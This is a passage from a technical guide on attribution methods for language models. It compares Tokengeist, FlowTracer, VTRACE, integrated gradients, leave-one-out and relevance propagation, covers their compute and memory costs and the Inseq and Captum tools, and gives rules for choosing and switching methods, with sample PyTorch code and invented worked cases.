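The search continues for up to eight steps and then drops weak links. In the airline conversation described above, it passed through the assistant's earlier decision on eligibility to reach both the customer's health reason and the tool result that listed the insurance.

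Tang and colleagues built a test set of 3,970 statements from 685 conversations, each with a graph of the turns it depends on. Across four open-weight models, Tokengeist found 82% to 94% of the original sources, compared with 11% to 38% for single-step attribution. With average attention or AT2 as the underlying method, the F1 score for links between turns rose by 23 to 44 points.

A search that visits more turns will tend to find more sources, so the share of sources found needs to be read alongside the F1 score for links. Tang and colleagues also ran Tokengeist with a text-similarity score that uses nothing from the model under study. On the larger dataset, this found 76.5% of the sources, but most of its graph was wrong, and its F1 score for links was only 14.7. Average attention with Llama 3.1 8B found 89.1% of the sources and had a link F1 score of 52.5.

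The rule for tool results accounts for a third to a half of the gain in F1 but almost none of the gain in sources found. On the larger dataset, the rule raised the share of sources found by at most 4 percentage points, while the full search raised it by 33 to 71.

Language models wrote the reference graphs, and people checked samples and settled some disagreements. The test therefore measures agreement with a reasonable account of the conversation, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. Similarly, when an open-weight model reads a closed model's transcript, its attention can help locate likely sources but doesn't show what the closed model relied on.

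### Flow through reasoning and images

FlowTracer, which Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, designed for reinforcement learning, looks for the generated tokens that carry information from the question to the answer. It averages attention weights into a graph, then removes routes that never reach the answer. For token i, it computes

h(i) = Σₖ Wᵢₖ h(k)

where k runs over later tokens, Wᵢₖ is the attention from k to i, and h measures how much influence reaches the answer. Each link then gets the weight Wᵢₖh(k)/h(i), so the flow out of every token sums to 1. If a token has a link of 0.3 to a dead end and one of 0.1 to a token that leads to the answer, all its flow takes the second link.

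Dong and colleagues tested FlowTracer's scores on school maths problems with Qwen3 4B. They blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and had the model regenerate the rest. Blocking the tokens with the most flow changed the answer in 45.9% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random tokens and 14.9% for those with the least flow. The high-flow tokens were often punctuation, line breaks and repeated variable names. FlowTracer is therefore useful for finding where information collects during reasoning, but a highly ranked comma is little help in identifying which evidence in the prompt mattered.

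VTRACE, by Yuan and colleagues, scores both image patches and words. It takes each token's contribution, subtracts the average for tokens of the same kind (image or text), and measures how far the result points in the same direction as the update to a later token's vector. It then adds up all direct and indirect paths with the same kind of matrix sum as CAGE. In one example where the answer depended on a police officer's cap, direct attribution ranked the relevant patch 164th of 176, following the single strongest path ranked it 51st, and adding up all paths ranked it 2nd.

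Text tokens tend to outrank image patches when the two are ranked together, so VTRACE also rescales the image scores. It replaces first the image, then the text, then both with padding, and measures the fall in the response's log-probability each time. If the falls are 3, 5 and 10, the image's Shapley value is (3 + 10 − 5)/2 = 4 and the text's is 6, so image patches receive 40% of the total score.

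On six visual reasoning benchmarks with Qwen3-VL 8B, VTRACE beat seven other methods. When the test ranked image and text together, it improved the insertion area by 7.1% and the deletion area by 18.0%. Removing the indirect paths worsened its deletion area from 0.187 to 0.273, while removing the rescaling worsened it only to 0.200. Indirect paths mattered far more here than in FlashTrace's test on MoreHopQA, although the models, tasks and ways of combining paths differ.

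The same six benchmarks are relevant to the conflicting findings on information flow routes. Every method explained the complete response, and AttnLRP had a lower joint deletion area than the routes on five of the benchmarks. AttnLRP may therefore have done poorly in the text-only comparison partly because it explained only the answer there.

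## Software, run time and memory

The number of forward and backward passes gives a good first estimate of how much compute an attribution method needs. The table below gives formulas for these numbers, where n is the number of input units, m the number of integration steps and k the number of random subsets. The last two columns give the results for a 1,000-token prompt with 40 sentences.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total when scoring tokens | Total when scoring sentences |
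|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input×gradient, relevance propagation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, m = 50 | m | m | 100 | 100 |
| Random subsets, k = 256 | k | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 0 | 1,001 | 41 |

Leave-one-out and integrated gradients cost the same when

n + 1 = m(1 + r)

where r is the cost of a backward pass divided by the cost of a forward pass. With 50 steps and r = 1, the right side is 100, so the crossover is at 99 units. Leave-one-out is cheaper for a prompt with fewer units than that, and integrated gradients are cheaper for one with more. The crossover falls to 31 units with 16 steps and rises to 599 with 300.

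The ratio r is close to 1 only if the program skips the derivatives with respect to the model's weights. For each matrix multiplication in the forward pass, a training program does two in the backward pass, one for the derivative with respect to the input and one for the derivative with respect to the weights. Attribution needs only the first. Unless the researcher freezes the weights, PyTorch computes both, which raises r to about 2 and the 50-step crossover to 149 units.

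The formulas also assume a single target score. If a researcher wants separate scores for each of 200 answer tokens, leave-one-out needs no extra passes, because every forward pass already gives the log-probabilities of all 200. Gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each answer token, so integrated gradients with 50 steps would take 50 forward and 10,000 backward passes. Adding up the log-probabilities first reduces this to 50 of each, but gives only one set of scores for the whole answer.

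Finally, the formulas apply when the model processes a saved answer in one pass. Generating a new 500-token answer for each altered prompt takes 500 successive steps instead. With a service that returns only text, sampling 100 answers for a 40-sentence prompt and for each of its 40 altered versions means paying for 4,100 answers.

### Batching, prefix caching and larger units

Batching runs several altered prompts at once. It makes better use of the graphics processor (GPU), especially with short prompts that would leave much of it idle, but it doesn't reduce the arithmetic. Integration steps can share a batch too, although each one needs its own memory for the backward pass. Deleting text produces prompts of different lengths, which the program has to pad. Scoring the original prompt with and without padding is a quick way to check that padding doesn't change the result.

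Prefix caching avoids recomputing the unchanged start of a prompt. In a language model, a word can't affect the vectors at earlier positions, so a program can save the keys and values for those positions and restart where the text first changes. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens of instructions and a 1,000-token document, followed by a saved 100-token answer. Without caching, each leave-one-out run processes about 2,100 tokens. Caching reduces this to the text after the deleted sentence, about 600 tokens on average, which cuts the work by a factor of about 3.5.

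Prefix caching helps less with methods that remove a random half of the sentences. On average, only one sentence comes before the first removed sentence, so caching saves little computation beyond that for the instructions. Gradient methods can cache a prefix only if its tokens don't need scores.

Larger units reduce the number of passes leave-one-out needs, from 1,001 to 41 in the table, but they don't make gradient methods faster. Scoring paragraphs first, as described earlier, can reduce the number of leave-one-out passes further. For ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, scoring sentences only in the two highest-scoring paragraphs takes 31 passes instead of 101.

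### Measured times

Huang and Chan timed their methods on IMDb film reviews, using one GPU with 48 GB of memory. The last column gives each method's time on Llama divided by the time for attention, which takes one forward pass.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, seconds per review | Mistral 7B, seconds per review | Llama time in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 0.31 | 0.32 | 1 |
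| Grad-ELLM | 0.32 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Input×gradient | 0.63 | 0.80 | 2 |
| Gradient norm | 0.63 | 0.81 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 6.45 | 9.05 | 21 |
| ReAGent | 17.5 | 18.7 | 56 |
| Value zeroing | 45.2 | 47.8 | 146 |

The times for input×gradient fit the assumption that a backward pass takes about as long as a forward one. Integrated gradients should take as long as 32 forward passes but took only as long as 21, probably because Huang and Chan ran eight steps at a time. At that rate, 50 steps would take as long as about 65 forward passes. Leave-one-out would then match that time at around 65 units if it runs one prompt at a time, and at closer to 100 if batching speeds up both methods equally.

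Value zeroing also roughly fits its formula of one extra pass per token. Huang and Chan's Soft-NS test kept 80 words, so if its random scores averaged one half, the reviews were about 160 words long, close to the 146 passes in the table. Grad-ELLM is faster than input×gradient, perhaps because its backward pass can stop at the earliest layer it uses. ReAGent was timed with a cap of 32 rounds, so an uncapped run could take longer.

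Forward-only decomposition can be slow even though it needs no backward pass. Jantsch and colleagues timed DePass against their own method, Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP), which uses one forward and one backward pass. They report the time for a whole run in seconds but not the number of prompts in each run, so the ratios are more useful than the times themselves.

| Model | Known 1000: LTP | Known 1000: DePass | SQuAD: LTP | SQuAD: DePass | SQuAD ratio |
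|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0 | 14.9 | 129 | 5,452 | 42 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.3 | 15.7 | 142 | 6,987 | 49 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.0 | 9.0 | 119 | 4,905 | 41 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.6 | 16.9 | 171 | 10,809 | 63 |

DePass took two to three times as long on the short factual statements in Known 1000, but more than 40 times as long on SQuAD, where each prompt includes a passage. It carries a separate vector for each input token at every position, so its computation grows quickly with prompt length. On SQuAD with Llama 3.1 8B, it was no faster than activation patching, which runs a separate forward pass for each part and took 5,371 seconds. The hundredfold speed-up of information flow routes was relative to a circuit search, so it doesn't conflict with these results.

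For long answers, Liang and colleagues compared DeltaTrace with one round of FlashTrace on 16 prompts, using Qwen3 8B. They ran each method once to warm up, then three more times, and took the median time for each prompt. DeltaTrace took 11.40 seconds in total and FlashTrace took 12.16, or about 0.7 and 0.8 seconds per prompt. Peak memory differed more, at 18.76 GB for DeltaTrace and 21.49 GB for FlashTrace. If each weight uses 16 bits, the model's weights take up about 16.4 GB of each figure, which leaves roughly 2.4 GB and 5.1 GB for everything else.

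These three sets of times come from different hardware, prompts and code, so they can't be combined into one ranking. Timing ten of a project's own prompts, including the longest, can give a better estimate.

### What fills the memory

The following estimates are for one prompt on Llama 3.1 8B, with each number stored in 16 bits (two bytes). The model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and its internal vectors have 4,096 entries.

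| Item | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| Values saved for a backward pass | about 5 GB | about 50 GB |
| Input to each layer only | 0.26 GB | 2.6 GB |
| Attention weights, all positions | 2 GB | 205 GB |
| Attention weights, last position only | 2 MB | 20 MB |
| DePass vectors in one layer, scoring tokens | 8 GB | 819 GB |
| DePass vectors in one layer, scoring 40 units | 0.33 GB | 3.3 GB |

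A backward pass needs values from every layer of the forward pass. A batch of eight integration steps on a 1,000-token prompt would need about 40 GB for these values plus 16 GB for the weights, too much for a 48 GB GPU. The simplest remedy is a smaller batch, which gives the same scores apart from rounding. Another is gradient checkpointing, which saves only the input to each layer and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This adds about one forward pass, so it raises r from 1 to about 2. DeltaTrace also recomputes values one layer at a time.

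In Hong and colleagues' DePass, the memory needed for these vectors grows with the square of the prompt length. The feed-forward rule also computes a share for every neuron, token and position. With about 14,000 neurons per layer, storing all these shares at once would take more memory than storing the vectors.

A program can limit memory use by processing the input tokens in batches, but this takes longer. Batching probably explains why DePass and LTP both peaked at about 17 GB on SQuAD despite the large gap in speed. Scoring sentences instead of tokens saves memory and time, but it changes the scores, as the "Darrieux" example showed.

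### Fused attention kernels

A fused attention kernel, such as FlashAttention, is a GPU program that computes attention in small blocks and discards each block's weights after using them. This saves the 205 GB in the table but leaves no attention weights to return. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many attribution tools use to load models, setting `attn_implementation="eager"` selects the ordinary calculation, which keeps the weights. Depending on the version, requesting weights without this setting can cause an error, return nothing or switch to the slower ordinary calculation. A researcher should confirm that the weights exist and that each row sums to 1.

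Researchers often don't need to store the full attention matrices. To explain one next token with raw attention, they need only the weights at the last position, which they can recompute from the saved queries and keys. Attention rollout needs every position but averages over heads, so it can store one matrix per layer, about 64 MB in total for 1,000 tokens.

Gradient methods work with fused kernels that support a backward pass. Relevance propagation can use them too, with a small change to the kernel's inputs. For CP-LRP, detaching the queries and keys makes the attention weights constant. For AttnLRP, the code multiplies the gradient by one half for the values and one quarter each for the queries and keys, which gives the split described earlier. Neither version needs to store the attention matrix.

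### Quantised models

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 GB at 16 bits but 35 GB at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version fits on one large GPU. Huang and Chan ran Llama 3.1 70B this way on an 80 GB GPU, including for the gradient methods.

Some quantised formats support only forward passes, which rules out gradients and relevance propagation. Even when a backward pass works, the attribution scores describe the quantised model, which may behave differently from the original. Before using the quantised model as a substitute, a researcher should compare the two models' target scores on a few prompts. Summing integrated gradients in 32-bit precision also helps, because rounding errors can accumulate over many steps.

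### Inseq and Captum

Inseq is the most convenient starting point for comparing families of methods on text generation. Inseq builds on Captum, a general attribution library for PyTorch, and loads models through Transformers. Bau Lab's course notes list these methods:

- **Gradients:** gradient norm, input×gradient, integrated gradients, and a variant of integrated gradients whose path stays closer to real word embeddings
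- **Attention and value vectors:** attention weights and value zeroing
- **Altered text:** occlusion, LIME and ReAGent

The supported models listed in the notes include GPT-2, GPT-NeoX, Llama, BLOOM and translation models such as Marian. Gitpedia, a directory of software projects, dates version 0.7.0 to February 2, 2026. The project's README, as copied by the software index Ecosyste.ms, specifies Python 3.10 to 3.12, so users with a newer version may need a separate environment.

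Several of Inseq's settings are easy to misread:

- **Steps:** An example in Bau Lab's notes sets `n_steps=5` with a comment that this generates five tokens. The setting controls the number of integration steps, so the example would compute integrated gradients with only five steps. The length of the output belongs in `generation_args`.
- **Target score:** The default target is the token's probability. Researchers can select the logit or a contrastive target instead.
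- **Signs:** Earlier versions combined the scores within each token's embedding by taking their norm, which discards the sign. Version 0.7.0 added new ways to combine scores, so a project should state which one it used.
- **Saved answers:** For models such as GPT-2 and Llama, the text passed as the answer has to begin with the full prompt.

Captum suits researchers who want to choose their own input units or add a method to existing PyTorch code. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, the `LLMAttribution` class accepts text and supports leave-one-out (called `FeatureAblation`), exact and sampled Shapley values, LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME and KernelSHAP can't score each output token separately. A companion class supports gradient methods.

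By default, `LLMAttribution` uses the log-probability as its target, whereas Inseq uses the probability. Two researchers who both report "occlusion with default settings" may therefore be explaining different quantities.

Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* describes improvements to prompt attribution in version 0.8.0 and a plan to deprecate Captum Insights, the library's visual interface, in the next major release. This makes Captum Insights a poor choice for new projects. Captum's *Model Interpretability for PyTorch* gives Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 as the minimum versions.

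### Tools for particular methods

The next table describes five more specialised tools as they worked in 2025. Their interfaces and supported models can change, so users should check the current documentation and record the version or commit they use.

| Tool | Methods | Models | Main trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Scores based on Shapley values, from altered text | Any model a program can call repeatedly | The usual text method groups neighbouring tokens, so its scores aren't plain Shapley values |
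| LXT | AttnLRP and CP-LRP | Families with existing patches, including Llama and Qwen | If a patch doesn't apply, the code may return ordinary input×gradient |
| LLM Transparency Tool | Information flow routes, as an interactive graph | Models that the TransformerLens library can load | The graph doesn't directly give token scores |
| DePass code | DePass for tokens, heads, neurons and directions in the internal vectors | Llama and Qwen families | Memory grows with the square of the prompt length |
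| nnsight | Access to internal vectors and gradients, for writing any method | Most PyTorch models | The researcher has to write and test the attribution method |

For text, SHAP replaces removed tokens with the model's mask token or, if there isn't one, with an ellipsis.

With LXT, the researcher should patch the model code before loading the model, then compare the results with those of the unpatched model. The logits should match, but the scores should differ from the unpatched model's input×gradient scores. If both match, the patch probably had no effect.

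Ferrando and Voita released the LLM Transparency Tool with their paper. The tool is useful for exploring one prompt at a time, but a study of several hundred prompts needs a script. Hong and colleagues tested DePass on Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, so its code may need changes to run on newer architectures. Jantsch and colleagues also published code for Layer-wise Target Propagation.

### Integrated gradients in plain PyTorch

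The following code computes integrated gradients for the difference between the logits of "is" and "are". It needs only PyTorch and Transformers, and it includes the completeness check.

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "gpt2"
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name).float().eval()
model.requires_grad_(False)            # skip weight derivatives

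ids = tok("The key to the cabinets", return_tensors="pt").input_ids
target, foil = [tok.encode(w, add_special_tokens=False)
                for w in (" is", " are")]
assert len(target) == len(foil) == 1   # one token each

def score(e):
    z = model(inputs_embeds=e).logits[0, -1]
    return z[target[0]] - z[foil[0]]

x = model.get_input_embeddings()(ids)
m = 50                                 # integration steps
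total = torch.zeros_like(x)
for k in range(1, m + 1):
    e = (x * k / m).requires_grad_()
    total += torch.autograd.grad(score(e), e)[0]
ig = (x * total / m).sum(-1)[0]        # one signed score per token

for t, s in zip(tok.convert_ids_to_tokens(ids[0]), ig):
    print(t, round(s.item(), 3))

with torch.no_grad():
    change = score(x) - score(torch.zeros_like(x))
print("sum of scores:", ig.sum().item())
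print("measured change:", change.item())
```

The last two numbers should be close. If they aren't, the researcher should increase `m`. The reference is a zero embedding for every token, but GPT-2 adds its position vectors afterwards, so the reference still contains information about position.

Running the same prompt through a library helps find hidden defaults. If the library's integrated gradients differ from these scores with the same number of steps, it probably uses a different target score, reference or rule for combining the entries of each embedding.

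## Choosing a first method and deciding when to switch

A researcher can choose an attribution method in six steps. The researcher makes most of the choice before computing any scores, then tests it in a pilot on the project's own prompts.

1. Write down the question, with the target score, units and reference that fit it. "Would the answer change without this document?" calls for occlusion, while "Which tokens supplied this vector's content?" calls for decomposition.
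2. List what the model's owner provides. Without the weights, occlusion is the only option.
3. Count the units that need scores in a typical prompt.
4. Multiply the passes per prompt by the number of prompts, and add the faithfulness tests, which can take more passes than the scores.
5. Run a pilot on about 50 prompts that the main analysis won't use.
6. Fix the method and its settings, then score the remaining prompts once.

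### Matching the project to a method

If several rows of this table fit a project, the researcher should use the highest one. Except for closed models, the check comes from a different family than the first method, so it's less likely to share that method's errors.

| Project | First method | Check | Reason for the first method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | Leave-one-out with whole documents or paragraphs | Replacing the key fact with a false one | Every other family needs the weights |
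| Response with long reasoning | DeltaTrace on the whole response | Removing top-scored sentences and generating new responses | Two forward passes and one backward pass, whatever the length |
| Several thousand prompts or more for one model | AT2 | Leave-one-out on about 100 prompts | Many prompts share the cost of training |
| Question about the contents of an internal vector | DePass | Plausible replacements for top-scored tokens | It splits every internal vector among the tokens |
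| Facts that probably appear several times | Sampled Shapley values for paragraphs | AttnLRP | Single removals miss repeated evidence |
| Answer copied from a passage | Mean attention weights | Deleting the top three passages | Strong results on SQuAD for one forward pass |
| Judgement about a whole text | Leave-one-out with sentences | Layer-wise Target Propagation | Token rankings were often near random on film reviews |
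| Up to about 100 units | Leave-one-out with plausible replacements | AttnLRP | A direct measurement, with no more passes than integrated gradients at 50 steps |
| More than about 100 units | AttnLRP and CP-LRP | Occluding ten top-scored and ten random units | Two passes per prompt for each version |

The row on repeated facts has some experimental support. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses attribution to decide which parts of a context to keep, found that leave-one-out is reasonable on a small budget but that Shapley values are better when accuracy matters.

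For classifiers, a probe similar to AT2 is another option when there are many prompts. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) trained a linear model to predict leave-one-out effects from attention weights. The probe added 2% to 7% to the classifier's running time, while leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long as the probe. The training set had 44,747 questions with about eight units each, so producing its leave-one-out scores would take roughly 400,000 passes, as many as running leave-one-out directly on about 10,000 of the paper's test questions, which averaged 37 units.

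The probe beat leave-one-out on 20 of 24 models at ranking a piece of human-marked evidence first. The two methods did about equally well when removing one unit could change the prediction substantially, but leave-one-out did worse when the evidence was duplicated. Because this test compares rankings with human-marked evidence, it measures plausibility. The probe also found evidence for the right answer when the classifier had chosen a wrong one, which helps a user who wants a citation but not a researcher who wants to know what caused the error.

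### When to switch

Seven observations should make a researcher reconsider the method. Each has a cheaper check to try first.

| Observation | Check first | If the problem remains, switch to |
|---|---|---|
| Scores do no better than random rankings in the pilot | Whether the code passes its own checks, and every ranking removes the same number of tokens | A method from another family |
| Gradients are near zero on a confident output | Whether the target is a probability. If so, use a logit difference | Integrated gradients or occlusion |
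| Integrated gradients don't sum to the score change | Twice as many steps, with extra points near the reference | Relevance propagation |
| Top tokens are punctuation or the first position | Whether removing them changes the target score | AttnLRP, or occlusion for a short prompt |
| No single removal has any effect | Whether removing everything has an effect | Group removals or Shapley values |
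| The conclusion changes with the reference | Which reference matches the question | Occlusion with realistic replacements |
| The run would exceed the budget | Larger units or fewer prompts | A method with one forward and one backward pass |

Vanishing gradients on confident outputs are also the reason Jantsch and colleagues start Layer-wise Target Propagation from logits instead of probabilities.

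Punctuation at the top of a ranking is a warning sign. In Kancharla's test on film reviews, attention rollout often highlighted stopwords, punctuation and the classifier's special first token, while integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful". But punctuation can carry information, as it did in the FlowTracer tests, so ranking it highly doesn't prove that the method failed. If deleting the punctuation leaves the target score unchanged, its high scores probably reflect an attention sink or a bias toward early positions.

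When removing each document on its own has no effect on the answer, switching methods helps only if the answer disappears when all the documents are removed. In that case, the documents probably repeat the same evidence.

Facts are repeated within documents often enough to plan for. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) used Claude to find every location of the facts needed for 420 questions about documents with text, tables and charts, and two people checked a sample. In the main test set of long documents, about a fifth of the questions needed a fact that also appeared outside the location listed in the benchmark. In financial reports, 14 out of 26 questions did.

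They then hid facts from four models, in prompts that contained at least one extra copy of the fact. Between 41% and 56% of correct answers stayed correct when only the listed location was hidden but became wrong when every known copy was hidden. GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model, kept 94% of its correct answers in the first condition and 53% in the second. These figures come from only 25 to 32 correct answers per model and apply only to documents that repeat the fact.

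Regression on random removals didn't fully solve the problem. Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite with 128 removals and found that when a fact was repeated, its listed location scored about a third as much as the location of an unrepeated fact. The scores of all the copies added up to roughly the score of an unrepeated fact. A researcher can therefore group passages that state the same fact before ranking them. Even then, the result shows only that the answer depends on the fact, because no combination of removals can identify which copy the model read.

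A search can avoid scoring every passage separately when a long prompt would exceed the budget. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) uses an informed search to make Shapley values and other attribution methods more efficient on long contexts. Like some other searches, it discards low-scoring groups, so the pilot should include some prompts with repeated facts.

### When to report a disagreement

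Two methods can pass the pilot and still rank tokens differently. If they measure different things, switching from one to the other would only hide a result. For example, occlusion may give a sentence no credit because another sentence repeats it, while decomposition shows that the model copied content from both. The write-up should include both findings and how often the methods disagreed.

A researcher should switch only when a method fails a test that doesn't depend on which words it ranked highest. Otherwise, the choice of method is biased towards the researcher's hypothesis. If each method has a 10% chance of ranking the expected word first by luck, the chance that at least one of six independent methods does so is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Trying three references with each method would raise it to 85% if all 18 results were independent. Real methods share assumptions, so the actual figures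 would be lower, but there would still be a bias.

The researcher should therefore write the switching rule before the main run. For example:

- Start with AttnLRP on 50 pilot prompts.
- If the 95% interval for its improvement over random rankings includes zero, try leave-one-out on 50 new prompts.
- If leave-one-out fails too, report both failures and make no claims about individual tokens.

Bau Lab's notes also suggest recording predictions in advance, showing examples with unexpected results, and asking colleagues to judge the scores without knowing which method produced them.

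### A pattern that disappeared under SmoothGrad

A brain-imaging study shows why a striking pattern needs checking with a second method. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) used brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*. They predicted each person's brain activity from a language model's internal vectors, then attributed the prediction error to individual words. They also attributed the model's next-word predictions to words, and compared the two sets of important words.

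The main analysis used integrated gradients with a zero reference and 20 steps. In Llama 3.2 1B, the important words clustered at several distances from the most recent word, a wave-like pattern that the other models didn't show. Llama also predicted brain activity best of the five main models, so a reader could easily have linked the two findings.

Input×gradient produced the same waves, but averaging integrated gradients over five noisy copies of the input (SmoothGrad) removed them. The waves also disappeared with contexts of 80 words instead of 640 and with a second set of stories, and they did not appear in Qwen2 1.5B, which has a similar architecture. Proietti and colleagues concluded that the pattern came from an interaction between the text and the context, amplified by raw gradients, rather than from a stable feature of Llama's architecture.

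SmoothGrad alone could not have settled this, because averaging can remove real detail as well as noise, and each noisy copy used only five integration steps. The second set of stories is stronger evidence that this is not a general property of the model, while the shorter contexts are weaker evidence because peaks more than 80 words back can't appear in them.

The study's main conclusion held under all three methods. The words that mattered for predicting brain activity overlapped little with those that mattered for predicting the next word. But Proietti and colleagues reported that some details changed. With SmoothGrad, three models gave early words more prominence in brain prediction than in next-word prediction, the reverse of the main result.

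All three methods use gradients, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared error. As a further check, the study replaced the top-scored words with other words from the chapter. This damaged next-word prediction far more than replacing random words did. Replacing random words already damaged the prediction of brain activity considerably, and replacing the top-scored words damaged it as much or more. The check therefore supports the next-word scores more strongly than the brain scores.

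Attribution for brain activity took about 4,300 GPU hours across the three methods. When attribution takes this much compute, a team can run its second method on a random sample first, then extend it if an important pattern changes.

### Three worked cases

These cases use invented results. In the first, a researcher has 500 prompts of 60 tokens and wants to know which words push an open model with 8 billion parameters toward the wrong verb form. Leave-one-out takes 61 passes per prompt, or 30,500 in total. At 0.3 seconds per pass, about the time Huang and Chan measured on longer film reviews, the run would take 2.5 hours. Integrated gradients with 50 steps would take 50,000 passes. The researcher chooses leave-one-out with plausible replacements, uses a logit difference as the target and checks the results with AttnLRP.

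Scoring 50 pilot prompts with leave-one-out takes 3,050 forward passes, and testing the scores takes another 23,000. The test compares the leave-one-out ranking with 20 random rankings and two based only on position, using ten removal steps and two kinds of removal. The area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, is 0.18 lower for leave-one-out than the random average, and this difference has a standard deviation of 0.25 across prompts. The 95% interval for the improvement is 0.11 to 0.25, so leave-one-out passes the test.

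AttnLRP and leave-one-out rank the same word first in 38 of the 50 prompts. The researcher reports the 12 disagreements but doesn't switch, because leave-one-out passed the pilot and directly measures the effect in question. Testing all 450 remaining prompts in the same way would take 207,000 passes, or about 17 hours, so the final faithfulness test uses a random 100 of those prompts.

In the second case, a closed model reads 20 documents of 500 tokens each and gives a contract's end date as June 30. The service returns only text, so the researcher samples 100 answers to each of 22 prompts: the full prompt, 20 prompts with one document missing, and one with no documents. This takes 2,200 answers and about 20 million input tokens.

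| Documents in the prompt | Answers that say June 30 |
|---|---|
| All 20 | 94% |
| Any 19 | 90% to 97% |
| None | 3% |

The documents clearly matter, but removing any one of them has no effect, so the researcher switches to keeping one document at a time and sampling 20 answers for each. When the prompt keeps only document 4, 11 or 17, the model gives the date in at least 18 of 20 answers. It does so at most twice with any other document. This test takes only 400 answers and about 200,000 input tokens. Removing all three from the full prompt lowers the share of answers giving the date to 5%, and changing the date to July 31 in all three makes the model answer July 31 in 91% of samples.

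Keeping one document at a time works here because each of the three is enough on its own to produce the answer. If the model had needed two documents together, keeping only one of them would not have produced the answer. Removing either one from the full prompt would have changed the answer, so the two tests complement each other.

In the third case, an open model works on a delivery-planning problem. It reads a 2,000-token prompt of 40 sentences and writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer. Explaining every response token separately would take 10,000 backward passes even with relevance propagation. Pan and colleagues note that explaining a response half this long with integrated gradients can take more than 10 hours. The researcher instead applies DeltaTrace to the whole response. Replacing the prompt sentences lowers the response's log-probability by 600. DeltaTrace assigns 210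 of this drop to an instruction to show every step and 95 to a sentence that limits each truck to 18 pallets.

As a check, the researcher generates ten new responses from the full prompt, then removes each of the five top-scored sentences in turn and generates ten responses each time. At 50 tokens per second, the 60 responses take 3.3 hours one at a time. Checking all 40 sentences would take about 23 hours. The original answer appears in nine of the ten responses to the full prompt, eight of the ten without the instruction and one of the ten without the pallet limit.

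The difference between nine and eight could easily be due to chance, but the drop to one is clear. The instruction scored highest because it affected the wording of thousands of tokens, while the pallet limit determined the answer. Since this is still the pilot, the researcher can narrow the target to the part of the reasoning where the model first works out the number of trucks, then test that choice on new prompts.

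If the intermediate steps matter too, CAGE can trace credit through them. Combined with relevance propagation, it would need about 400 backward passes for 400 reasoning sentences. Walker and Ewetz ran 40 faithfulness tests with two 8-billion-parameter models on MoreHopQA and a set of factual problems. CAGE beat direct attribution in all of them, by 11% on average.

### How this advice differs from the Bau Lab course

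Bau Lab's notes give students good advice on avoiding bias, which is to test several references, compare methods with random and frequency-based rankings, and not choose a method because it gives the result they want. Their recommendations for particular methods are less well supported by measurements from 2025 and 2026.

| Use | Course recommendation | Recent measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Quick exploration | Plain gradients or attention rollout | On SQuAD with Llama 3.1 8B, mean attention scored 72.4, rollout 28.9 and plain gradients −3.3 |
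| Reliable attribution | Integrated gradients, or the variant with a path closer to real words | On SQuAD, integrated gradients scored 61.6 with Llama 3.1 8B but 8.6 with Qwen3 4B |
| Validation | Ablation as ground truth | Hiding one copy of a repeated fact often leaves the answer unchanged |
| Transformers in general | Gradient methods over LIME and SHAP | LIME selected supporting sentences better than leave-one-out, but large tests against gradients are missing |

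For quick exploration, averaging the attention weights is a better choice than rollout. It takes no more passes and did better on all three of Jantsch and colleagues' datasets with Llama 3.1 8B. Plain gradients can still be useful, since the gradient norm was among the best methods on BoolQ's yes/no questions.

The evidence against integrated gradients is less decisive. Some of the poor results came from tests with few steps or an unsuitable reference. Kancharla's comparison agrees with the course, although it relied on visual inspection. Integrated gradients are still a reasonable choice if they pass the completeness check and the pilot. The course's comparison table omits relevance propagation, which takes far fewer passes and did well at finding the subject of a verb.

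Integrated gradients, like LIME and SHAP, give each token one score and add the scores up, so they can't represent every interaction between tokens. The course prefers gradients to LIME and SHAP because transformers don't combine tokens additively, but that objection applies to integrated gradients too. With LIME or ContextCite, a researcher can measure how much this matters by checking how well the fit predicts the effects of removals it didn't use. If the predictions are poor even with more runs, the researcher should score larger groups of text or report the interactions directly.
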